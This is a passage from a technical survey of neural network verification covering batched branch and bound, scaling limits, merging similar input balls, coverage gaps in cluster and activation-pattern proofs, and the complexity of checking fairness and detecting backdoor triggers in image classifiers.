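| Base network, easy | 522 | 94 | 12 | 7.9 |
| Base network, medium | 1,335 | 362 | 42 | 8.6 |
| Base network, hard | 2,875 | 1,384 | 634 | 2.2 |
| Wide network | 3,326 | 737 | 375 | 2.0 |
| Deep network | 2,855 | 287 | 82 | 3.5 |

The gains are far below the batch sizes of 200 and 400, probably because even one subquery gives the processor many neurons to work on at once. The gain on the hard queries may be larger than it looks, because 13 percent of them timed out with batches. If the average counts each timeout as 3,600 seconds, as seems likely, timeouts account for about 468 seconds of the 634-second average.

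When Xu and colleagues ran subqueries in batches but left the slopes α at their initial values, the bounds were so loose that the verifier was slower than BaBSR in all five groups. Even with good slopes, the method needs far more subqueries than BaBSR (2,589 compared with 585 on the easy queries), but it is faster because each one takes so little time.

Their bound propagation also can't detect when splits contradict each other. Suppose a network computes max(0, x) − max(0, x), which is always 0, and the verifier splits on both neurons. Two of the four cases are impossible because they require x to be negative and non-negative at once. Bound propagation still computes a lower bound of −1 in those cases, so it can never prove that the output is at least 0. To keep the verifier complete, Xu and colleagues solve linear programs when the list of open subqueries grows to 12,000.

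Later programs use larger batches. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* describes a 2021 verifier that processes 100 to 1,600 subqueries per batch and computes up to 45,000 bounds at once, because it also processes the neurons of a layer in parallel. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), α,β-CROWN can cut an input box into tens of thousands of pieces and bound them simultaneously. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) say in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that one pass can process up to hundreds of thousands of subqueries.

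Memory then becomes the limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the weights of wide networks between two graphics processors, which reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 percent and left the bounds exactly the same. During branch and bound, however, the slopes α take up more memory than the weights, so dividing the weights helps less. Vorobyov and Ilyushin traced an apparent 27-fold advantage for two processors in early runs to a difference in settings that gave the two versions different amounts of work.

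Comparisons between verifiers can mislead in the same way when only one of them uses batches. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier for attacks that change a few pixels by any amount. On convolutional networks, it was 11.5 times as fast as its closest rival, which can't use batches. With all parallelism switched off for both, it was only 1.1 times as fast, so most of the advantage came from batching. On fully connected networks, it was still 5.5 times as fast, which must come from the search method. Without parallelism, FocusBranch solved 432 queries within the time limit, compared with 1,020 on four graphics processors. Deng and colleagues also gave it fewer samples for planning its search, which may explain part of that drop.

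### How much extra machines can achieve

Since the worst-case count is 2ᵏ for k unstable neurons, doubling the number of machines makes up for one more unstable neuron. A thousand machines make up for log₂ 1,000, or about ten. At a millisecond per case, with the work perfectly divided, the times are:

| Unstable neurons | One machine | 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 days | 18 minutes |
| 40 | 35 years | 13 days |
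| 50 | 36,000 years | 36 years |

By the same count, an eightfold gain from batches offsets only three more unstable neurons. Real queries are rarely this hard, but when the search grows exponentially, extra machines only delay the point at which it becomes infeasible. Making ten more neurons stable, for example by using a smaller region, helps about as much by this count as using a thousand machines.

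Suppose many independent queries run on M machines, the total work is W machine-hours, and the longest query takes t hours. The run takes at least W/M hours and can't be shorter than t. If every idle machine takes the next waiting query, the run takes at most W/M + t hours, because all machines are busy until the last query to finish starts, and that query takes at most t hours. Adding machines therefore helps a lot while W/M is much larger than t, but hardly at all once W/M is much smaller than t.

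At DeepSafe's limit of 12 hours per cluster, checking all 7,100 ACAS Xu clusters would take up to 85,200 machine-hours, or nearly ten years on one machine. A thousand machines would finish within four days, and 7,100 machines within 12 hours. Using more machines than that would require splitting the work on individual clusters, either by label or by dividing the cluster into pieces. The true total would be lower because many queries finish early. However many clusters run at once, some would still reach the time limit without an answer, as in DeepSafe's own runs.

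Without such a limit, a few slow queries can determine the finishing time. Irfan and colleagues had about 76,000 boxes for each drone network, with a mean solving time of 14 seconds, or about 300 hours of work per network. Split evenly over 1,000 machines like theirs, that work would take about 18 minutes. But about one in 370 of the boxes they sampled did not finish within 20 minutes, so a typical network would have about 200 boxes that each take longer than those 18 minutes.

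Running queries separately can add work. The queries for different wrong labels in one cluster have the same region, and therefore the same bounds on the hidden layers, but separate machines may each compute those bounds again. Katz and colleagues suggested sharing information about which ReLUs are fixed, but warned that a ReLU fixed in one region may not be fixed in another, or may be fixed in the opposite state. Sharing this information is safe between labels for the same region and from a region to its parts, but not between clusters.

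### Verifying similar balls together

Verification queries for different regions can still share work if the network treats their inputs in nearly the same way. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) uses this in BaVerLy, a complete verifier that takes a set of images with the same label and checks local robustness in a small L∞ ball around each. BaVerLy combines several balls into one query, whereas α,β-CROWN bounds the pieces in a batch separately but at the same time.

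BaVerLy first runs every image through the network and records which ReLUs are active. If a neuron is active for one image and inactive for another, it will be unstable in any region that contains both images and everything between them. The program therefore groups images that differ in as few neurons as possible. It then handles each group in these steps:

1. It computes bounds for each ball separately, up to a chosen hidden layer.
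2. From that layer on, it looks for a counterexample starting from any of the balls' ranges.
3. If there is none, every ball in the group is safe.
4. If there is one, the program identifies the ball it came from, checks that ball alone through the whole network, and continues with the others.

The second step must not fill the gaps between the balls. Suppose a neuron's output lies between 1 and 2 for one ball and between 5 and 6 for another. A single range from 1 to 6 would include 3, which neither ball can produce, and might lead to a false counterexample. BaVerLy gives each ball a variable that must be 0 or 1 and requires exactly one of them to be 1. For ball i with the range from lᵢ to uᵢ, the neuron's output y must satisfy

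y ≥ lᵢIᵢ and y ≤ uᵢIᵢ + U(1 − Iᵢ),

where U is the largest of the upper limits. If I₁ = 1, the output must lie between 1 and 2, and the conditions for the other ball exclude nothing. The variable that equals 1 also shows which ball to check again. To remove that ball from the group, the program sets its variable to 0 and continues the search without starting over.

The best group size changes during a run because the most similar images come first and the remaining ones have less in common. BaVerLy learns this size during the run by measuring how many balls it proves per second with each size. Choosing sizes at random made it 1.5 to 4.5 times slower.

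Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen compared BaVerLy with MIPVerify, the verifier it is based on, which checks one ball at a time. Both used eight threads. On sets of 100 MNIST or CIFAR-10 images with the same label, BaVerLy was 2.3 times faster on average. The largest speed-up was 4.1, on an MNIST network with 500 ReLUs, where the time fell from 24 hours to 6. On the first 100 test images, which have mixed labels and so form smaller sets, the speed-up was between 1.4 and 2.6.

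The layer at which BaVerLy combines the balls matters a great deal. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen also tried drawing one box around each group at the input layer. In ten hours, this version proved at most 2 of about 100 balls, while the full method settled all 98 balls in a similar set in 1.4 hours. Even the closest pair of MNIST test images differs by 0.33 in some pixel, far more than the radius of 0.05 in this test, so a box around both contains many inputs that belong to neither ball. A DeepSafe cluster also replaces several points with one region at the input layer. Its proof covers the inputs between the points, which BaVerLy's does not, but on images, including those inputs makes the region much harder to verify.

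The worst-case count gives a rough rule for when merging helps. Checking m balls with k unstable neurons each takes up to m·2ᵏ cases. If the merged region has k′ unstable neurons, merging reduces the count only if k′ − k is less than log₂ m. Merging four balls can therefore add at most one unstable neuron before the benefit disappears, and merging eight can add at most two. In practice, BaVerLy can tolerate much larger differences. On one network with 3,604 ReLUs, it took one to nine minutes to verify groups whose images differed in up to 70 neurons. Some of these neurons may lie before the layer where BaVerLy combines the balls, and others may already have been unstable in one of the balls.

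Whether merging saves time also depends on the number of machines. On the same network, verifying eight images of the digit 1 together took about four to six minutes. MIPVerify took an average of 83 seconds per image, or 11 minutes for eight, so merging roughly halves the time on one machine. With eight machines, separate runs could finish in a minute or two, unless one ball is unusually slow. Merging is therefore better when there are many more balls than machines, the balls are similar enough, and the network processes them similarly.

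## What proofs on clusters leave unproved

An input in a gap between clusters has no guarantee, however fast the verifier is. To find out how much this matters, researchers have counted how many new inputs fall inside regions built from older data.

### Boxes around sentences

*NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) reports such a count for two classifiers that act as filters for a chatbot. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other medical questions. Each classifier has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and takes as input an embedding, a list of 30 numbers that a separate language model computes from the sentence.

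Casadio and colleagues' first experiment resembles DeepSafe. They grouped the training sentences of one class with k-means, drew a box around each cluster, and shrank the boxes to exclude sentences of the other class. For comparison, they also drew a small cube around every single sentence. They then used ERAN, an incomplete verifier, to try to prove that each region has one label. To imitate new inputs, they generated variants of the sentences with typos, missing words and similar changes, 144,500 for the identity questions and 11,209 for the medical ones. The shares of variants in the table count all regions, whether or not ERAN proved that they have one label.

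| Regions | Identity: proved | Identity: variants inside | Medical: proved | Medical: variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box for the whole class | 0% | 50.9% | 0% | 37.1% |
| Boxes around 50 to 250 clusters | 0–1.3% | not given | 0–4.1% | not given |
| Cubes of half-width 0.05 | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Cubes of half-width 0.005 | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |

The regions that ERAN could verify contain almost no new sentences, and it could verify almost none of the larger regions. It did badly on the clusters because their boxes are large. Even with 250 clusters, the average box for identity questions has about 600 million times the volume of a cube of half-width 0.05. ERAN's limitations may explain part of the failure, since using the complete verifier Marabou raised the verified share of medical cubes of half-width 0.05 from 5 to 38 percent. Casadio and colleagues give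 no Marabou results for the clusters.

Verification succeeded more often on boxes drawn around several variants of one sentence. For identity questions, these boxes have about the same volume as the cubes of half-width 0.05, but Marabou verified 11.7 percent of the boxes and only 1.8 percent of the cubes. When training also included attacks inside the boxes, the share verified rose to 45 percent for these boxes and 82 percent for similar medical boxes.

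In a final experiment, the variants also included rephrasings by a language model, Vicuna. With the best networks, the verified boxes contained 21.7 percent of 44,013 variants of identity questions and 70.6 percent of 15,530 variants of medical questions. These figures probably overstate the coverage of real questions. The medical variants come from the same 989 sentences and the same methods as the variants that define the boxes. Most should therefore lie in the box of their own sentence, and the share inside verified boxes should be close to the 73.5 percent of boxes that Marabou verified. Casadio and colleagues acknowledge that some unseen medical questions lie outside all the verified boxes.

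Their measurements also support verifying regions close to the data. The boxes around word-level variants of identity questions fill only about 6 × 10⁻²³ of the volume of a box around all the training sentences, yet they contain 47.7 percent of the variants in the first test set. Their small volume is therefore a weak objection to cluster proofs, because most of the space corresponds to no sentence. For the same reason, covering infinitely many points is less impressive than it sounds, since few points in a verified box are embeddings of real sentences. The proof does cover any new sentence whose embedding falls in the box, which a test of the original sentence would not.

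### Regions defined by activation patterns

Small balls around training images can miss new images entirely. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a handwritten 1 from the MNIST test set and the training image closest to it. The network labels an altered image at an L∞ distance of 0.2 from that training image as an 8, so any ball that a verifier can prove safe around the training image must have a radius below 0.2. The test image is further away than that, so no such ball contains it. The paper reports that balls around training images cover 0 percent of the test images.

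They therefore defined regions by the network's internal behaviour instead of by distance:

1. A program runs all training images of one digit through the network and counts how often each ReLU is active.
2. If a ReLU is active for at least 99 percent of the images, the region requires it to be active. If it is active for at most 1 percent, the region requires it to be inactive. The other ReLUs may take either state.
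3. The verifier checks whether any input that meets all these requirements receives a different label.

The requirements form a neural activation pattern. The region that the pattern defines can be large and irregular, but the verifier never has to split on the ReLUs that the pattern fixes. Katz and colleagues had suggested fixing ReLUs in this way, but here the data determine which states to fix.

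Marabou proved that every input matching the pattern for the digit 1 receives the label 1. The pattern matches 959 of the 1,135 test images of that digit, or 84 percent, and no test images of other digits. The proof concerns only the digit 1, although Geng and colleagues present 84 percent in their abstract as the share of MNIST data. The patterns for the other nine digits match 71 to 82 percent of their test images, but each also matches one to four images with other labels. Geng and colleagues report no proofs for the whole regions those patterns define.

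The 99 percent threshold is a compromise. If the pattern includes only ReLUs that have the same state for every training image of a 1, it matches 99 percent of the test images of a 1, but also eight images of other digits. With a 90 percent threshold, the pattern includes many more ReLUs and matches only 11 percent of the test images of a 1.

Geng and colleagues also combined patterns with balls. They took seven images for which attacks had already found counterexamples in small balls. When they added the 99 percent patterns as a condition, Marabou proved six of the images robust at a radius of 0.3. The counterexamples lie outside the verified region because they don't match the pattern, but the network is unchanged and an attacker can still use them.

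A user can at least tell when the guarantee applies. Running the network on an image shows which ReLUs are active, so a program can check them against the pattern with almost no extra computation. If they match, the proof covers the prediction. They don't match for 16 percent of the test images of the digit 1, so the proof doesn't cover those predictions.

Patterns can also be wasteful, because some requirements may be unnecessary for the proof. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, drop them one at a time, keeping each change if Marabou can still prove the region safe. They illustrate the effect on the set of inputs for which the ACAS Xu advisory is "weak left" in a head-on encounter:

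| Verified region | Share of the "weak left" set |
|---|---|
| Boxes around three inputs | 4.2% |
| A separate pattern for each of the three inputs | 7.6% |
| One pattern shared by the three inputs | 10.6% |
| One pattern learned from the whole set | 26.4% |
| The same pattern without unnecessary requirements | 32.4% |

The comparison favours patterns because it uses only three boxes, and a user could draw more. But even the best pattern leaves two-thirds of the set unproved. On large image classifiers such as VGG-19, Geng and colleagues could estimate minimal patterns but found it impractical to verify them.

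### Dividing the whole domain

When a network has few inputs, a user can avoid gaps by dividing the whole domain into cells. Irfan and colleagues did this for their drone collision-avoidance networks after finding that they were not robust everywhere. Their robustness figures already excluded the strips between areas with different advisories, where disagreements are most likely. The networks matched the lookup table's advisory in 94.4 percent of its states.

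A wrong advisory matters only if it can lead to a collision, so Irfan and colleagues analysed the networks together with the aircraft's motion. They fixed the speeds of the two aircraft at 186 and 142 feet per second, which left the intruder's position and heading as the varying inputs, and proceeded as follows:

1. A program divided the possible positions and headings into 34.6 million cells.
2. For each cell, the verifier ReluVal determined which advisories the network could give anywhere in it.
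3. From the equations of motion, the program computed every cell that the aircraft could reach one second later under any of those advisories.
4. It repeated the last step as the time until the loss of vertical separation counted down from 100 seconds to zero. It then checked whether the aircraft could be within 500 feet of each other horizontally, which counts as a near midair collision.

No such state was reachable. ReluVal took about four hours per network on average. An earlier attempt with 6.86 million cells had been inconclusive, because larger cells make the approximations looser.

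The networks can be safe without being robust everywhere, because safety requires only that the whole sequence of advisories keep the aircraft apart, not that the network give the table's advisory at every input in a box. If the network advises a weak left turn where the table has a strong one, the aircraft turns more slowly for a second and then receives a new advisory. The analysis allows for these errors, since it follows every advisory that the network can give in each cell.

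Agreement with the table would not guarantee safety either. Irfan and colleagues ran the same analysis on the table itself, and repeated both analyses with a tolerance on the turn rates of the two aircraft:

| Tolerance on turn rates | Guaranteed separation, networks | Guaranteed separation, table |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 ft | 781 ft |
| 0.1 degrees per second | 819 ft | 410 ft |
| 0.2 degrees per second | 475 ft | 280 ft |

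With a tolerance of 0.1 degrees per second, the proof succeeds for the networks but not for the table. At 0.2 it fails for both. A failed proof doesn't show that either system is unsafe, since the approximation may include states that the aircraft can never reach. But the proof without tolerance assumes that the intruder flies straight and the drone turns at exactly the advised rate, which Irfan and colleagues call unrepresentative of real systems. Checking other speeds requires further runs.

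The proof therefore has gaps too, but they are in its assumptions about flight, not between the cells. The method depends on having few input variables. Splitting each of the 30 numbers in a sentence embedding into two ranges would already give about a billion boxes. Conversations also have no counterpart to the equations of motion that could define which ones are unsafe.

### Who decides the true label

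The verifier does not determine whether every input in a region deserves the label the network gives it, so that judgment has to come from another source. For the drone networks, the lookup table provides an answer for every input, because the system uses the nearest entry when an input falls between entries. Experts on collision avoidance still have to judge whether the table is right.

No such table exists for images or sentences. People can label examples, and a program can check whether any example with a different label falls inside a verified region. Casadio and colleagues did this and found a sentence with a different label in at most 3 of the 3,400 boxes for identity questions, and in none of the 989 medical boxes. One of the sentences was "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?", which the dataset doesn't count as a question about being a machine. A low count is encouraging,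 but the check can find errors only among sentences that already have labels.

Those labels may be wrong, because Casadio and colleagues usually assumed that a variant keeps the label of the original sentence. For example, Vicuna rephrased a question about whether the chatbot was human as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about the chatbot's identity. Two people checked 290 variants. They considered the label still correct for 70 to 88 percent of the variants Vicuna wrote, depending on the person and the dataset. Their agreement on which labels were correct was below the usual standard. If people disagree about the labels of individual sentences, a claim about the label of every point in a box is even less certain.

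Digits have the same problem on a smaller scale. When a label disagrees with a verified region, the label may be wrong. Geng and colleagues (2022) show a test image labeled 7 that matches a pattern for 1, and they note that people also find some of these images hard to tell apart.

Users can reduce the harm from labelling errors by choosing which class to verify. Casadio and colleagues verify only the class that the filter must not miss, such as medical questions. The filter catches every sentence inside a verified box. If the box contains a harmless sentence, the chatbot refuses to answer it, which is an inconvenience. The same kind of error in a box verified as harmless could let a dangerous question through.

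### Properties that compare inputs

Cluster proofs check inputs one at a time against an expected label. Some requirements are about pairs of inputs, and these can fail even when every cluster proof is correct. Suppose a network decides on loans and the applicant's sex is one of its inputs. It approves the men in one cluster and refuses the women in another, although their finances are the same. A verifier can prove that all inputs within each cluster get the same label, even though the network treats two otherwise identical people differently.

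To find this problem, a verifier must consider both applicants in the same query. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Adrian Wurm studies this requirement, called counterfactual fairness, along with two others. Monotonicity requires that, for example, a risk score never fall when a risk factor rises. Non-interference requires that the output not depend on secret inputs. For ReLU networks, checking any of the three is coNP-complete, so it is no harder in the worst case than proving an ordinary region safe. Existing solvers can therefore check these properties once a program has translated them into a form the solvers accept. Clusters don't help divide the task, because the two inputs in a pair may belong to different clusters or to none.

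Global robustness also compares pairs of inputs, but only nearby ones, so region-by-region proofs can help if the regions touch. Suppose boxes fill the whole domain and a verifier proves that each score varies by at most 0.1 within any box. If two inputs lie in boxes that share a boundary, their scores differ by at most 0.2, because each differs by at most 0.1 from the score at a shared point. This argument fails at the gaps between clusters. It also needs bounds on the scores, whereas DeepSafe proves only which label has the best score.

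### Backdoor triggers

A backdoor is harder to rule out. In the standard attack, a supplier trains an image classifier to behave normally unless an image contains a small patch with a particular pattern, in which case it outputs the label the attacker wants. The classifier can pass robustness checks on every cluster of ordinary images if the images with the patch lie outside the balls being checked.

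Wurm defines the detection problem for a patch in a known position, where each pixel can take only a finite set of values. The problem is to decide whether some way of filling in the patch, called a trigger, makes the network give the attacker's label to every allowed input that contains it. Checking one trigger is an ordinary query with the patch's pixels held constant. But a patch of 20 black-or-white pixels has 1,048,576 possible triggers, and the number doubles with each extra pixel.

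Wurm proves that this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. NP, at the first level, contains problems of deciding whether something exists, such as a counterexample. The corresponding class at the second level contains problems of deciding whether something exists that works against every possible response, such as a trigger that works on every image.

The proof starts from the problem of deciding, for a formula in two groups of variables, u and v, whether some choice of u makes the formula false for every choice of v. The network outputs the number of the formula's m clauses that are true, alongside a constant output of m − ½. The patch holds the values of u, and the attacker's label corresponds to the constant output. A trigger therefore works exactly when, with its values of u, no choice of v makes all m clauses true.

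The formula (u or v) and (u or not v) has two clauses, so the constant is 1.5. If the patch sets u to 1, both clauses are true, the count is 2, and the trigger fails. If the patch sets u to 0, v can make only one clause true. The count then never exceeds 1, even for values of v between 0 and 1, so the network always outputs the attacker's label and 0 is a working trigger.

If a method could always detect triggers with polynomially many robustness queries and polynomial other computation, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, meaning its higher levels would all reduce to a lower one. Most specialists consider this unlikely. This holds even if the method chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers, so it applies to any plan for checking clusters one by one or in parallel.

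The proof requires pixel values to come from a finite set. If the patch can take any real value, an attacker can set u to ½, the value that also invalidated the original proof that verification is NP-hard. Both u and "not u" then count as false in the network, so it can look backdoored when no permitted trigger works. Wurm suggests that this may be why detection programs that search over continuous values sometimes reconstruct triggers that nobody planted. It remains open whether detection is equally hard with real-valued triggers.

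Despite the theorem, local proofs can rule out some backdoors. Suppose a verifier takes one image of a stop sign, lets the patch's pixels vary over their full range, and proves that the image never receives the attacker's label. No trigger in that patch can then work on every image, because none works on this one. This proof takes a single query in which few inputs vary. But the method can fail to certify a network that has no backdoor, since every trigger might fail on some image without all of them failing on the same one. It also doesn't exclude a trigger that works on most images. For such triggers, Wurm cites a procedure by Pham and Sun that combines verification with statistical sampling to certify that no trigger of a given shape reaches a chosen success rate.
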